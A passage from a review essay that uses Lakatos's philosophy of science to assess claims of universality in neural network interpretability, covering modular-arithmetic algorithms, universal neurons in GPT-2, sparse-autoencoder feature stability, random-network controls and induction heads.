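where f is the frequency and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing real neurons with fitted waves. In networks without attention, they could do so in every layer and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers, waves of this form worked well only in the first layer, and for later layers the team had to add a term that depends on a + b. The simple form thus survived a real test in the first layer and needed amending in the others.

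The logarithmic prediction could also have failed, and it does in one kind of network. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table that turns each number into a position) learn all the available frequencies, about n/2 of them. McCracken and colleagues exclude these networks from the prediction, which Lakatos would call exception-barring, but say that they don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes the outcome.

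For the networks that remain, the growth in frequencies is a new prediction that came true. But Lakatos also required a new prediction to follow from the repair, and that link is weak here. The theorem assumes that the final scores are a sum of Clock scores, so someone who thinks Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms would predict the same growth for Clock networks, and probably something similar for Pizza networks. In a shorter paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues add that the two architectures follow nearly identical curves. This evidence is more relevant, although two algorithms that end with similar formulas might well need similar numbers of frequencies.

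The abstract algorithm is specific enough to exclude some networks, such as one that has only memorised its training examples, but not to show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

### A disc inside the Clock network

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) addressed that distinction in the second reply, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's inputs form when every pair (a, b) contributes one point. Their theorem assumes that the neurons are simple and that the two phases follow the same distribution. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the points form a disc made up of the sums of two positions on a circle, which are the Pizza's midpoints at twice the size. Otherwise the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, on which a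 and b keep separate positions. The theorem rules out the Clock's shape, a ring on which all pairs with the same sum share one point.

This theorem rules out the Clock almost immediately, because adding a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* never gives the product that a Clock needs. The theorem's relevance to real networks depends on whether their neurons are simple.

To check, the team downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted a group of neurons from each. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc. In the Clock model, the neurons also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of a Pizza. This was a small but severe test, because Zhong and colleagues had labelled the network a Clock themselves and a real Clock would have produced a ring.

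Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They qualify this in an appendix, because some first-layer neurons in networks with standard attention do contain a term that depends on a + b. Attention therefore supplies a little of the multiplication that the Clock was supposed to perform.

The two teams also used different matching rules, so their observations can both be correct. Zhong and colleagues deliberately defined the Pizza by the pattern in its output scores, not by the circuit that produces them. Model B is not a Pizza by that rule, since its distance irrelevance is 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the shape of the first layer, where Model B's published counterpart looks just like a Pizza.

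They also argue that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues measured, both reflect how far apart a neuron's two phases are. Constant attention makes it hard for a network to separate the phases, while standard attention allows some separation. On this view, the two algorithms are positions on a scale of phase separation, and the measured differences between Models A and B remain real.

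One of those differences still needs explaining. If Model B uses only a disc, its accuracy with one circle left should drop for pairs of nearly opposite numbers, as Model A's did. But Zhong and colleagues found that Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the two numbers. Perhaps the neurons with the extra term allow it to handle these pairs. Deleting those neurons and repeating the test with one circle would be a simple way to find out.

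### How close is close enough?

The second reply also compared the two attention designs with two networks without attention over many training runs: MLP-Add, which adds the positions of the two numbers before the first layer, and MLP-Concat, which passes them on side by side. According to the appendix, the comparison covered 703 networks of each architecture, but the main text gives 703 as the total.

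For each neuron, the team recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most. When the phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal where a = b. They then measured how far apart the resulting distributions were using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. They did the same for Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

| What they compared | Constant v. standard attention | Standard attention v. MLP-Concat |
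|---|---|---|
| Pair that excites each neuron most | 0.034 | 0.172 |
| Centre of each neuron's response | 0.021 | 0.195 |
| Distance of the most exciting pair from the diagonal | 0.071 | 0.570 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.099 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.236 |

The two attention designs are closer to each other than either is to MLP-Concat in every row. All the differences are still statistically significant, but significance alone is weak evidence here, because the team drew thousands of points from each distribution and even a trivial difference would be significant in a sample that large. The size of the difference matters more, and nobody had stated how large it would have to be to count against the claim that the networks are nearly the same.

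Without a tolerance, the verdict depends on which row is considered. A limit of 0.05 would have passed the first two comparisons and failed the third, although the first and third use the same neurons. Values in different rows are not strictly comparable, so each row would need its own limit. The paper describes the distance on gradient symmetricity as small in its text but labels it a "very strong difference" in its table. The team trained the two attention designs with different learning rates and different penalties on large weights, which may account for some of the gap.

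It would have been better to split the networks of one architecture into two halves, measure the distance between the halves, and set in advance the largest multiple of that distance at which two architectures would still count as the same. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem with their boundary. They describe distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of a Pizza but use 0.6 as the cut-off when they map the transition between the algorithms, so a network that scores 0.5 could fall on either side.

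### Does the torus count as the same thing?

MLP-Concat forms a torus in its first layer, not a disc, and the two shapes have different numbers of holes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this result as support for universality, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. They suggest that networks may learn "a universal manifold, or linear projections of it", where a manifold is a smooth shape such as a disc or a torus.

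Their theorem did predict that a torus forms when the phases are not equal, and they chose MLP-Concat as a plain example of this. Counting the torus and the disc as the same is a separate step, and it predicts very little. Every layer of simple neurons is a linear projection of the torus, whatever its phases, so the formula would have covered all networks equally well if half had formed discs and half had formed toruses.

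The claim is falsifiable because it excludes the Clock's ring. A trained transformer whose first-layer neurons formed a ring would refute it. But networks without attention have nothing that could multiply the inputs before the first layer, so as long as the numbers lie on circles, these networks could not refute the claim in this way.

The reply is more productive where it explains Zhong and colleagues' measures. If those measures reflect phases, a network that receives its inputs side by side should look like a Clock on both, even without attention. Zhong and colleagues' theory instead led them to expect that networks without attention would favour the Pizza. MLP-Concat, which has no attention and receives its inputs side by side, scored like a Clock, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance.

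An independent study also supports the phase explanation. To compare learning rules, Sager and colleagues trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, with the two inputs side by side. They checked for the Pizza in networks that generalised, covering thirteen of the rules, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in all of them. For three of these rules, adding the Pizza formula to a fit based on the Clock formula improved the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores. Sager and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as distinct algorithms and take these results to rule out the Pizza. But the Clock that Zhong and colleagues describe needs attention, which these networks lacked, so the results fit the phase explanation better. They count as use-novel support because the McGill group did not use these networks to form its explanation. Plotting the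 first layer to see whether it forms a torus would make the case stronger.

By Lakatos's criteria, the second reply is a better rescue than the first. It made a surprising claim about networks that its opponents had published, and its account of the phases has since fitted networks from another laboratory. But it rescues only a fairly weak form of universality. The frequencies a network learns vary from run to run, and the shape of the first layer depends on how the network receives its inputs. The learning rule also affects how widely the work is spread across neurons. Sager and colleagues estimate that it was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons under a standard rule, and about 254 when they changed the rule to give every neuron an equally strong learning signal.

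### Multiplication and the wrong instrument

Modular multiplication seemed to be another exception. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply use nearly all frequencies, rather than the handful they use for addition, which suggested a different and less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the difference to the usual method of splitting a network's activity into frequencies, which suits addition but not multiplication.

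Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every nonzero number is a power of 3. Multiplying these numbers means adding their exponents, so the product of 2 (3²) and 6 (3³) is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers analyzed a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 with the numbers ordered by exponent, a few frequencies again accounted for the embedding, and the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

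This rescue attributes the problem to the measurement method, as Prout's defenders did, but it allows much less adjustment than moving to a more abstract algorithm. Number theory fixes the right ordering, except for an arbitrary choice of which number to take powers of, and a network without this structure would still have used nearly all frequencies under the new analysis. For addition, *The Discrete-Log Clock* still describes the algorithm as rotation on a circle and calls it fully reverse-engineered, citing both Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues.

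## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features across training runs

Number theory gives researchers a good idea of what to look for inside a network trained on modular arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable theory of English text, so researchers who want to know whether two language models learned the same features must first decide what to compare. Some have compared single neurons, and others the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. In both cases, many of the neurons or features found in one training run have no counterpart in another. The networks may have learned different things, or neurons and SAE features may be the wrong units to compare.

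### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT2-medium, an early language model. To maximize the chance of finding universal neurons, they kept the architecture and training data the same and varied only the random seed. For each neuron in one version, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens of text.

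With 98,304 neurons to search, almost any neuron will find a partner that correlates with it a little. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search on scrambled copies. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which turned every neuron into a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. The mixtures carry essentially the same information as the neurons, so they should match just as well if single neurons have no special status. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the four other copies, of

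(best correlation with a real neuron) − (best correlation with a mixture).

A neuron whose best real partners average 0.8 and whose best mixtures average 0.2 therefore scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if it scores above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons met this threshold, slightly more than 1% of the total. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

The neurons that passed are often easy to interpret. Many respond to one particular word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Others respond to position in the text, to a comma just before the current token, or to a subject such as medicine.

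### Is one per cent a lot?

Nobody had said beforehand what share of neurons would count for or against universality, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. How to interpret the one per cent depends on which claim it is supposed to test.

The study gives strong evidence that some neurons recur, since a neuron could hardly average 0.5 above the scrambled baseline by accident. The neurons that passed also matched consistently, with correlations to the best and worst of the four other copies differing by only about 0.1 on average. But the study refutes, about as clearly as one study can, the claim that most neurons recur, because no reasonable threshold would raise the share that passed from 1% to a majority.

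The claim that the copies learned the same features is harder to judge, because two networks might share every feature and still fail this test if each spreads its features over many neurons in its own way. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. Activation patterns give this view some independent support. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a detector for one specific thing. The activations of the other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as a mixture of many unrelated signals would. But two networks that had learned different features and mixed them together would also show bell curves, so this evidence does not establish whether the features are shared.

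Gurnee and colleagues tested their hypothesis that universal neurons would be more likely to represent a single thing better than they tested the percentage, because the hypothesis could easily have turned out false. They also found a pattern that recurs without requiring any neuron to match. After about the middle of the network, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of words become steadily more common, until neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them near the very end. This pattern appears in all five seeds and in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. It is good evidence for weak universality, because the roles recur even though most of the individual neurons do not.

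### Problems with the baseline

GPT2-medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality might decline as models grow. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, offer another explanation. The score subtracts a baseline, which is the best match among the mixtures. If this baseline rises with model size faster than the best real match does, the share of universal neurons will fall even if larger networks are as similar to each other as smaller ones are. Shi and colleagues did not test this, but they propose checking it by using the same baseline for every model size.

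Neither explanation fits Pythia-160M very well. It has as many neurons as GPT2-small, but its share is close to GPT2-medium's, and Gurnee and colleagues report that its baseline correlations are almost identical to GPT2-medium's. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues also note that GPT2-small may be an outlier.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) identifies a smaller bias in baselines of this kind. A random mixture is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, while a real neuron's sign is fixed, so searching for the highest positive correlation favors the mixtures. The study therefore ignores the sign of the correlation when matching. Restoring the sign weakened only one conclusion, about a comparison with brain recordings. Gurnee and colleagues kept the sign, so they may have slightly undercounted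 universal neurons.

### Do universal neurons matter?

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, measured five copies of GPT2-small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They used three thresholds for excess correlation:

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
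| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The trend over training is similar in every column, but the share of neurons counted as universal changes almost fivefold between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report that one neuron in nine is universal, or one in forty. The definition also matters. Nandan and colleagues judge each pair of copies separately, whereas Gurnee and colleagues average over four, which may partly explain the higher figure at 0.5.

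Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. At the first measurement, the share of neurons that were universal was already more than four fifths of its final value, so most of the emergence happened before they began measuring. More than 80% of universal neurons, and more than 90% of those in the last two layers, were still universal at a later checkpoint.

They then deleted neurons to see which ones the model relies on. They report that deleting all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while deleting all the non-universal ones changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result is very surprising, since it would mean that about 94% of these neurons can be removed with almost no effect. They describe no control in which they deleted an equal number of non-universal neurons. A fair comparison should also match the size of the weights,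 because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large ones. Deleting neurons with large weights would probably do more damage whether or not other networks had them. The experiment shows that universal neurons affect predictions, but not that they do so because they are universal.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides up a network

If neurons are the wrong unit, SAE features are the obvious alternative. An SAE takes the activations at one layer, a list h of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and computes a much longer list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. From z it tries to rebuild the original list:

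z = σ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The function σ removes negative or small values. In the TopK design it keeps only the k largest. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, and some designs add a penalty for using many features at once.

This procedure does not take into account concepts or how the network uses its activations. A typical SAE has 16,384 features to reconstruct 768 numbers, and many different sets of features may do so about equally well. The learned features can therefore depend on the SAE's own random seed, which is separate from the network's.

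Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same model and data, with only the SAE's seed changed, can learn substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect on a larger scale by training 96 SAEs on one layer of one GPT-2 model, using the same text in the same order. A feature counts as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE has a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Accidental matches between random directions are unlikely at this threshold, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

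On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The proportions depend heavily on the design of the SAE:

| SAE design | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
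| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Every row describes the same layer of the same network. Two of the SAE designs each explain 90.2% of the variance, but one has three times as many unstable features as the other. Longer training reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

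In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched across two seeds fell as the SAEs got larger, from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Size may not be the only cause, because the largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active features, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing more active features makes TopK SAEs less stable. The number of matched features rose 38-fold, from 470 to 17,856, so the same results could be reported as a collapse in agreement or as an increase in shared features.

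### When two SAEs disagree about one network

Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on a single network, so all of the disagreement between the SAEs must come from the SAEs themselves rather than from differences between networks. Their result is therefore not evidence against universality.

This gives a way to correct comparisons between networks. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on each of two networks and finds partners for 60% of the features. If two SAEs trained on the same network agree on only 75%, then two identical networks would also score about 75%, and only the 15-point gap could reflect a difference between the networks. Unmatched features therefore count against universality only to the extent that their share exceeds the share found between SAEs trained on the same network.

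The 75% figure can't be assumed to hold for comparisons between networks. Each network has its own axes, so directions in two networks are not directly comparable, and researchers usually match features by the inputs that activate them. They would need to measure the ceiling with the same matching rule.

Researchers sometimes assume that an SAE's features are the features that the network has. The disagreement does refute this assumption, because at most one of two conflicting lists for the same network can be correct. A single SAE is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a particular feature or that another network lacks it.

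Michael Lan and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs reveal similar feature spaces across different language models. Nandan and colleagues summarise the result as "significant alignment". This does not contradict Paulo and Belrose. Alignment can be significant, meaning well above chance, while a large fraction of features have no partner. Two sets of features can also have a similar overall arrangement even if few individual features match. Lan and colleagues' result counts against the claim that the models have nothing in common, but ruling out that claim is a much weaker test of universality than matching features one at a time.

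Another approach is to hold the SAE fixed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* trained an SAE on one network and applied it to networks with other seeds. In small transformers, the correlations between the features' activations in the two networks were between 0.03 and 0.51. Rotating one network's activations to align with the other's raised the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.74. The SAE's agreement with itself on a single network was at least 0.96, so an unreliable SAE does not explain the remaining gap.

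The study repeated the experiment on Pythia-70m, a larger model. Before the rotation, at most 8% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. Afterwards, between 15% and 51% did, depending on the layer. The study concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. That seems too strong for Pythia-70m, where about half of the features or more stayed below 0.5 in every layer. The remaining mismatch isn't necessarily a difference in features, though, because an SAE fitted to one network may work badly on another for reasons that a rotation can't fix.

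### A matching direction may do a different job

The matching rule can also be too loose. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length, and the network may use the other half. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether features that match in direction also have the same effect on a network's output when deleted, using the image-processing networks DINOv2 and SigLIP.

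Out of 2,560 matched pairs in each setting, 304 (12%) passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 1,057 (41%) at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 1,790 (70%) at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. Almost none of the control pairs passed. The researchers had specified in advance that matched pairs should beat the controls by more than ten percentage points, and they did in every setting, although the interval for the weakest one had a lower end of 9.6%. The matches are therefore real, but at layer 6 nearly nine in ten do not extend to what the feature does.

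A comparison between networks would be unreliable with either an unstable SAE, which hides similarities that exist, or a loose matching rule, which produces matches that may not matter.

A better method might reduce the first kind of error. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes an alternative based on sparse coding and compares its consistency across seeds with that of existing methods on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The alternative was the most consistent on all three measures, whether features were matched by direction or by the images that activated them. Every method was applied to the same network, so this is further evidence that some of the disagreement comes from the SAE, though the comparison covered only three seeds.

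### Do subspaces recur where features do not?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even the unstable features reflect something reproducible. In their account, two SAEs might pick different feature directions that span the same subspace, a smaller space inside the full space of activations. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same flat field using axes at different angles.

To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, though Gerasimov and colleagues say this does not prove that it produces all of them in real models.

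In GPT-2, the unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but the difference is much smaller than in the artificial data. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, is 59–65% of the full space, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The plane in the artificial data took up 6%. A subspace found in one SAE accounts well for the unstable features in another, but a random subspace of similar size (460 of the 768 dimensions) would already capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction. The main comparison is between seeds and doesn't include this chance level.

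A different test is more convincing because it could have failed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a feature's direction whether it was unstable, then applied it to an SAE trained with another seed, where it worked almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between about 0.67 and 0.73, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. The unstable features of different SAEs therefore lie in similar regions.

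By Lakatos's standards this is a respectable rescue of SAEs, because it identifies the faulty assumption (that each subspace has only one natural set of axes) and yielded a prediction about new seeds that came true. Shi and colleagues expect an SAE's initialisation and regularisation to affect whether seeds agree on single directions within these subspaces, but to have much less effect on whether they agree on the subspaces themselves. They propose testing this by training SAEs with and without a penalty on large weights.

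This claim does little yet to rescue universality, because all 96 SAEs in the main experiment were trained on activations from one network. The recurrence of a subspace across those SAEs isn't evidence that it would recur in a second network. A claim about shared subspaces is also weaker than one about shared features, since two networks could share a 460-dimensional subspace and use it for different concepts. A defender of universality would have to show that such subspaces recur across networks trained from different seeds more than expected by chance, and that deleting them has similar effects in each network.

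The unstable features may matter less to the model than their number suggests. They are active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Automatic descriptions of them mention fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Deleting them also harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to allow for how rarely they are active. Someone comparing two networks could therefore start with the features that are stable in each, because a failure to match those would be hard to attribute to the SAE's seed.

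### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

Tests of agreement between networks also need a control for structure that does not come from training. Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produce features with plausible automatic interpretations. In the usual procedure, a language model describes a feature from the text that activates it, and researchers then test whether the description predicts where else the feature will be active. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score on this test can't be evidence that a network learned the concept in the description.

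Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that features from a random GPT-2 could also earn high scores. Stability across seeds, however, distinguished the trained network from the random one. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, SAEs on the trained network kept a large set of stable features, while SAEs on the random network lost nearly all of theirs. This partly answers Heap and colleagues by showing that, although automatic interpretation fails the control, SAEs do find something in trained networks that they don't find in random ones.

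Even a good measure can give an untrained network a fairly high score. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a method for identifying the neurons that carry a concept. Its measure of agreement between twin readings was 0.98–0.99 for trained networks and about 0.71 for two untrained ones. Without the untrained networks for comparison, 0.71 might have passed for fairly good agreement. Another measure, the overlap between the sets of neurons found in successive recordings, separated trained from untrained networks better, at 0.82–0.85 for trained networks and less than 0.29 for untrained ones.

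Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, think these are symptoms of a general problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues list similar results from random networks for most of the main interpretability methods. They argue that the problem is more than a missing correction, because the data often fit many incompatible explanations equally well, as with the XOR networks.

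Their immediate remedy is to run the whole method on a set of randomised networks as well and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

Probes are simple classifiers that read information off a network's activations, and one way to test them is to compare their accuracy on the trained network with their accuracy on random versions of it. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than 20 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. In a third experiment, probes were used to read the locations of places from Pythia-160m, and the last layers clearly beat the random versions.

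With 20 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is not significant at the usual 5% level if even one random network does as well as BERT. The failure on film reviews therefore does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its lead over the random networks did grow in the later layers. A test with several hundred random networks and more than 1,000 sentences might well have found a difference.

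A defender of SAEs or probes can also reply that a random network still passes on information from its input. A review containing the word "terrible" will produce different activations from other reviews whatever the weights are, and a probe that detects this has not made a mistake. In the location experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the later layers, and the word representations alone predicted locations better than guessing. The reply is fair, but a defender who makes it concedes that the method found structure in the text and not something the network had computed.

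Méloux and colleagues themselves call this comparison "a very low bar", and each kind of control excludes only one explanation. Gurnee and colleagues' scrambled neurons keep everything the network learned and remove only the neurons' special status, while random weights remove the learning. Neither control accounts for two language models being trained on the same text. Many universal neurons respond to a single word, and they might appear in any network that has to track common words. Researchers could check this by training networks on text with the words in random order. If the same neurons appeared there, their recurrence would be weak evidence that networks learn grammar or meaning in the same way.

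## Attention heads and circuits shared between language models

Researchers can also compare language models by their attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. There are few enough heads to examine one by one (GPT-2 small has 144), and some have a function simple enough to describe in a sentence. The best known of these is the induction head, which is also the leading candidate for a circuit that all transformer language models share.

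### Copying what came next last time

Suppose a model has read "Mrs Novak sneezed, so Mrs" and has to predict the next word. An induction circuit works in three steps:

1. At "Novak", a head in an early layer attends to the word before and records there that this word was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer attends to the position recorded as following "Mrs", which is "Novak".
3. The later head copies "Novak" forward, so the model becomes more likely to predict it.

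The induction head is the later of the two heads. It uses what the earlier head recorded, so the circuit needs two layers. The circuit works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) could trace this circuit through the weights of small transformers but not large ones, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, the head must attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, and make the model more likely to predict that token.

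This definition does not specify the circuit, so two models can both have induction heads but use different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also does induction another way. An earlier head attends to the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### Being present and being important

Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads form in transformers of every size, provided there is more than one layer. They also hypothesized that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text.

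The evidence for the first claim is strong. The team examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, and every one with at least two ordinary layers developed induction heads early in training. The detector found none in the ordinary one-layer models, which serve as a negative control because they can't contain the two-step circuit. However, the team trained each model only once, so the study doesn't measure how often a different seed would fail to produce an induction head.

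The claim is also less ambitious than it sounds, because attention is the only way a transformer can move information between positions. A model that can continue a repeated random sequence must therefore use some heads to fetch the next token from the first copy. Finding those heads adds little to the observation that the model can continue the sequence. The behavioural test does not show whether the heads rely on the same circuit in different models, which is harder to establish.

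Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. Early in training, the gap was under 0.15 nats. It then jumped to about 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same short period. The team acknowledged another possible explanation for this timing, which is that the model may first learn to combine layers at all during this period, and that would produce induction heads and several other mechanisms together.

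Two experiments tested the second claim more severely. In one, the team altered the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token and its predecessor. This gives a single layer the information that induction needs, so one-layer models were expected to show the jump, and they did. Lakatos would have approved of this prediction because it was new and followed directly from the proposed mechanism. Still, the result doesn't distinguish induction from other mechanisms that use the preceding token, since they would have benefited too.

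In the other experiment, the team removed heads one at a time. In small models consisting only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The team had no such results for its largest models and rated the evidence there as "medium, correlational".

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of this gap. It reports experiments in which three Qwen2.5 models had to predict artificial token sequences after all their induction heads were removed. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. That control makes the result convincing for this task, but induction heads should matter most in artificial sequences with recurring patterns, so the result doesn't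 show how much of the benefit of context in ordinary prose comes from these heads. Surveys sometimes omit this distinction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, for example, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe induction heads simply as key to in-context learning.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why induction heads form, using a simplified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. A defender of universality who blames a missing induction head on short training could use a result like this to say how much more training is needed, although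 the proof covers only the simplified model.

### Induction without attention

Mamba is a language-model architecture without attention heads. It reads text in order and keeps a running summary, called its state. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the architecture, reports that a two-layer version trained on sequences of 256 tokens performed an induction task perfectly on sequences of a million tokens. This shows that induction does not require attention, but it does not explain how Mamba performs the task.

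Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that Mamba's induction circuit is structurally analogous to the one in transformers, with a difference they call "Off-by-One". Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, using a component that mixes each token with the few before it. This resembles the blending that Olsson and colleagues built into their one-layer models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. Its evidence is that Mamba's states are similar at matching points of a repeated sequence. This is a fairly easy test, because a state that reflected only the last few tokens would pass it.

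Wang and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features between models, and they measured a ceiling for these comparisons by matching two SAEs trained on the same model. The best match for a feature of Pythia-160M had an average correlation of 0.74 in a Mamba of similar size, 0.76 in a Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.81 in a second SAE trained on the same Pythia. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 therefore arises within a single network, and changing the architecture lowers the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. However, the closest matches were mostly features that respond to individual tokens, and both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenization.

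### Heads that change jobs

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its main example was a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Earlier work found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated "John", inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

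In Pythia-160M, individual heads gained and lost roles during training. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. In another task, completing a range of years, the head that mainly produced the next item in a series lost this role late in training while a head six layers later took it over. The model's performance stayed roughly the same throughout these changes.

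Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed as well. They worked out the circuit at the end of training, then measured what share of the effect at each of the three steps came from heads of the expected kind. If unfamiliar heads had taken over a step, its share would have dropped. The shares stayed level across checkpoints and were also high in the larger models, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step.

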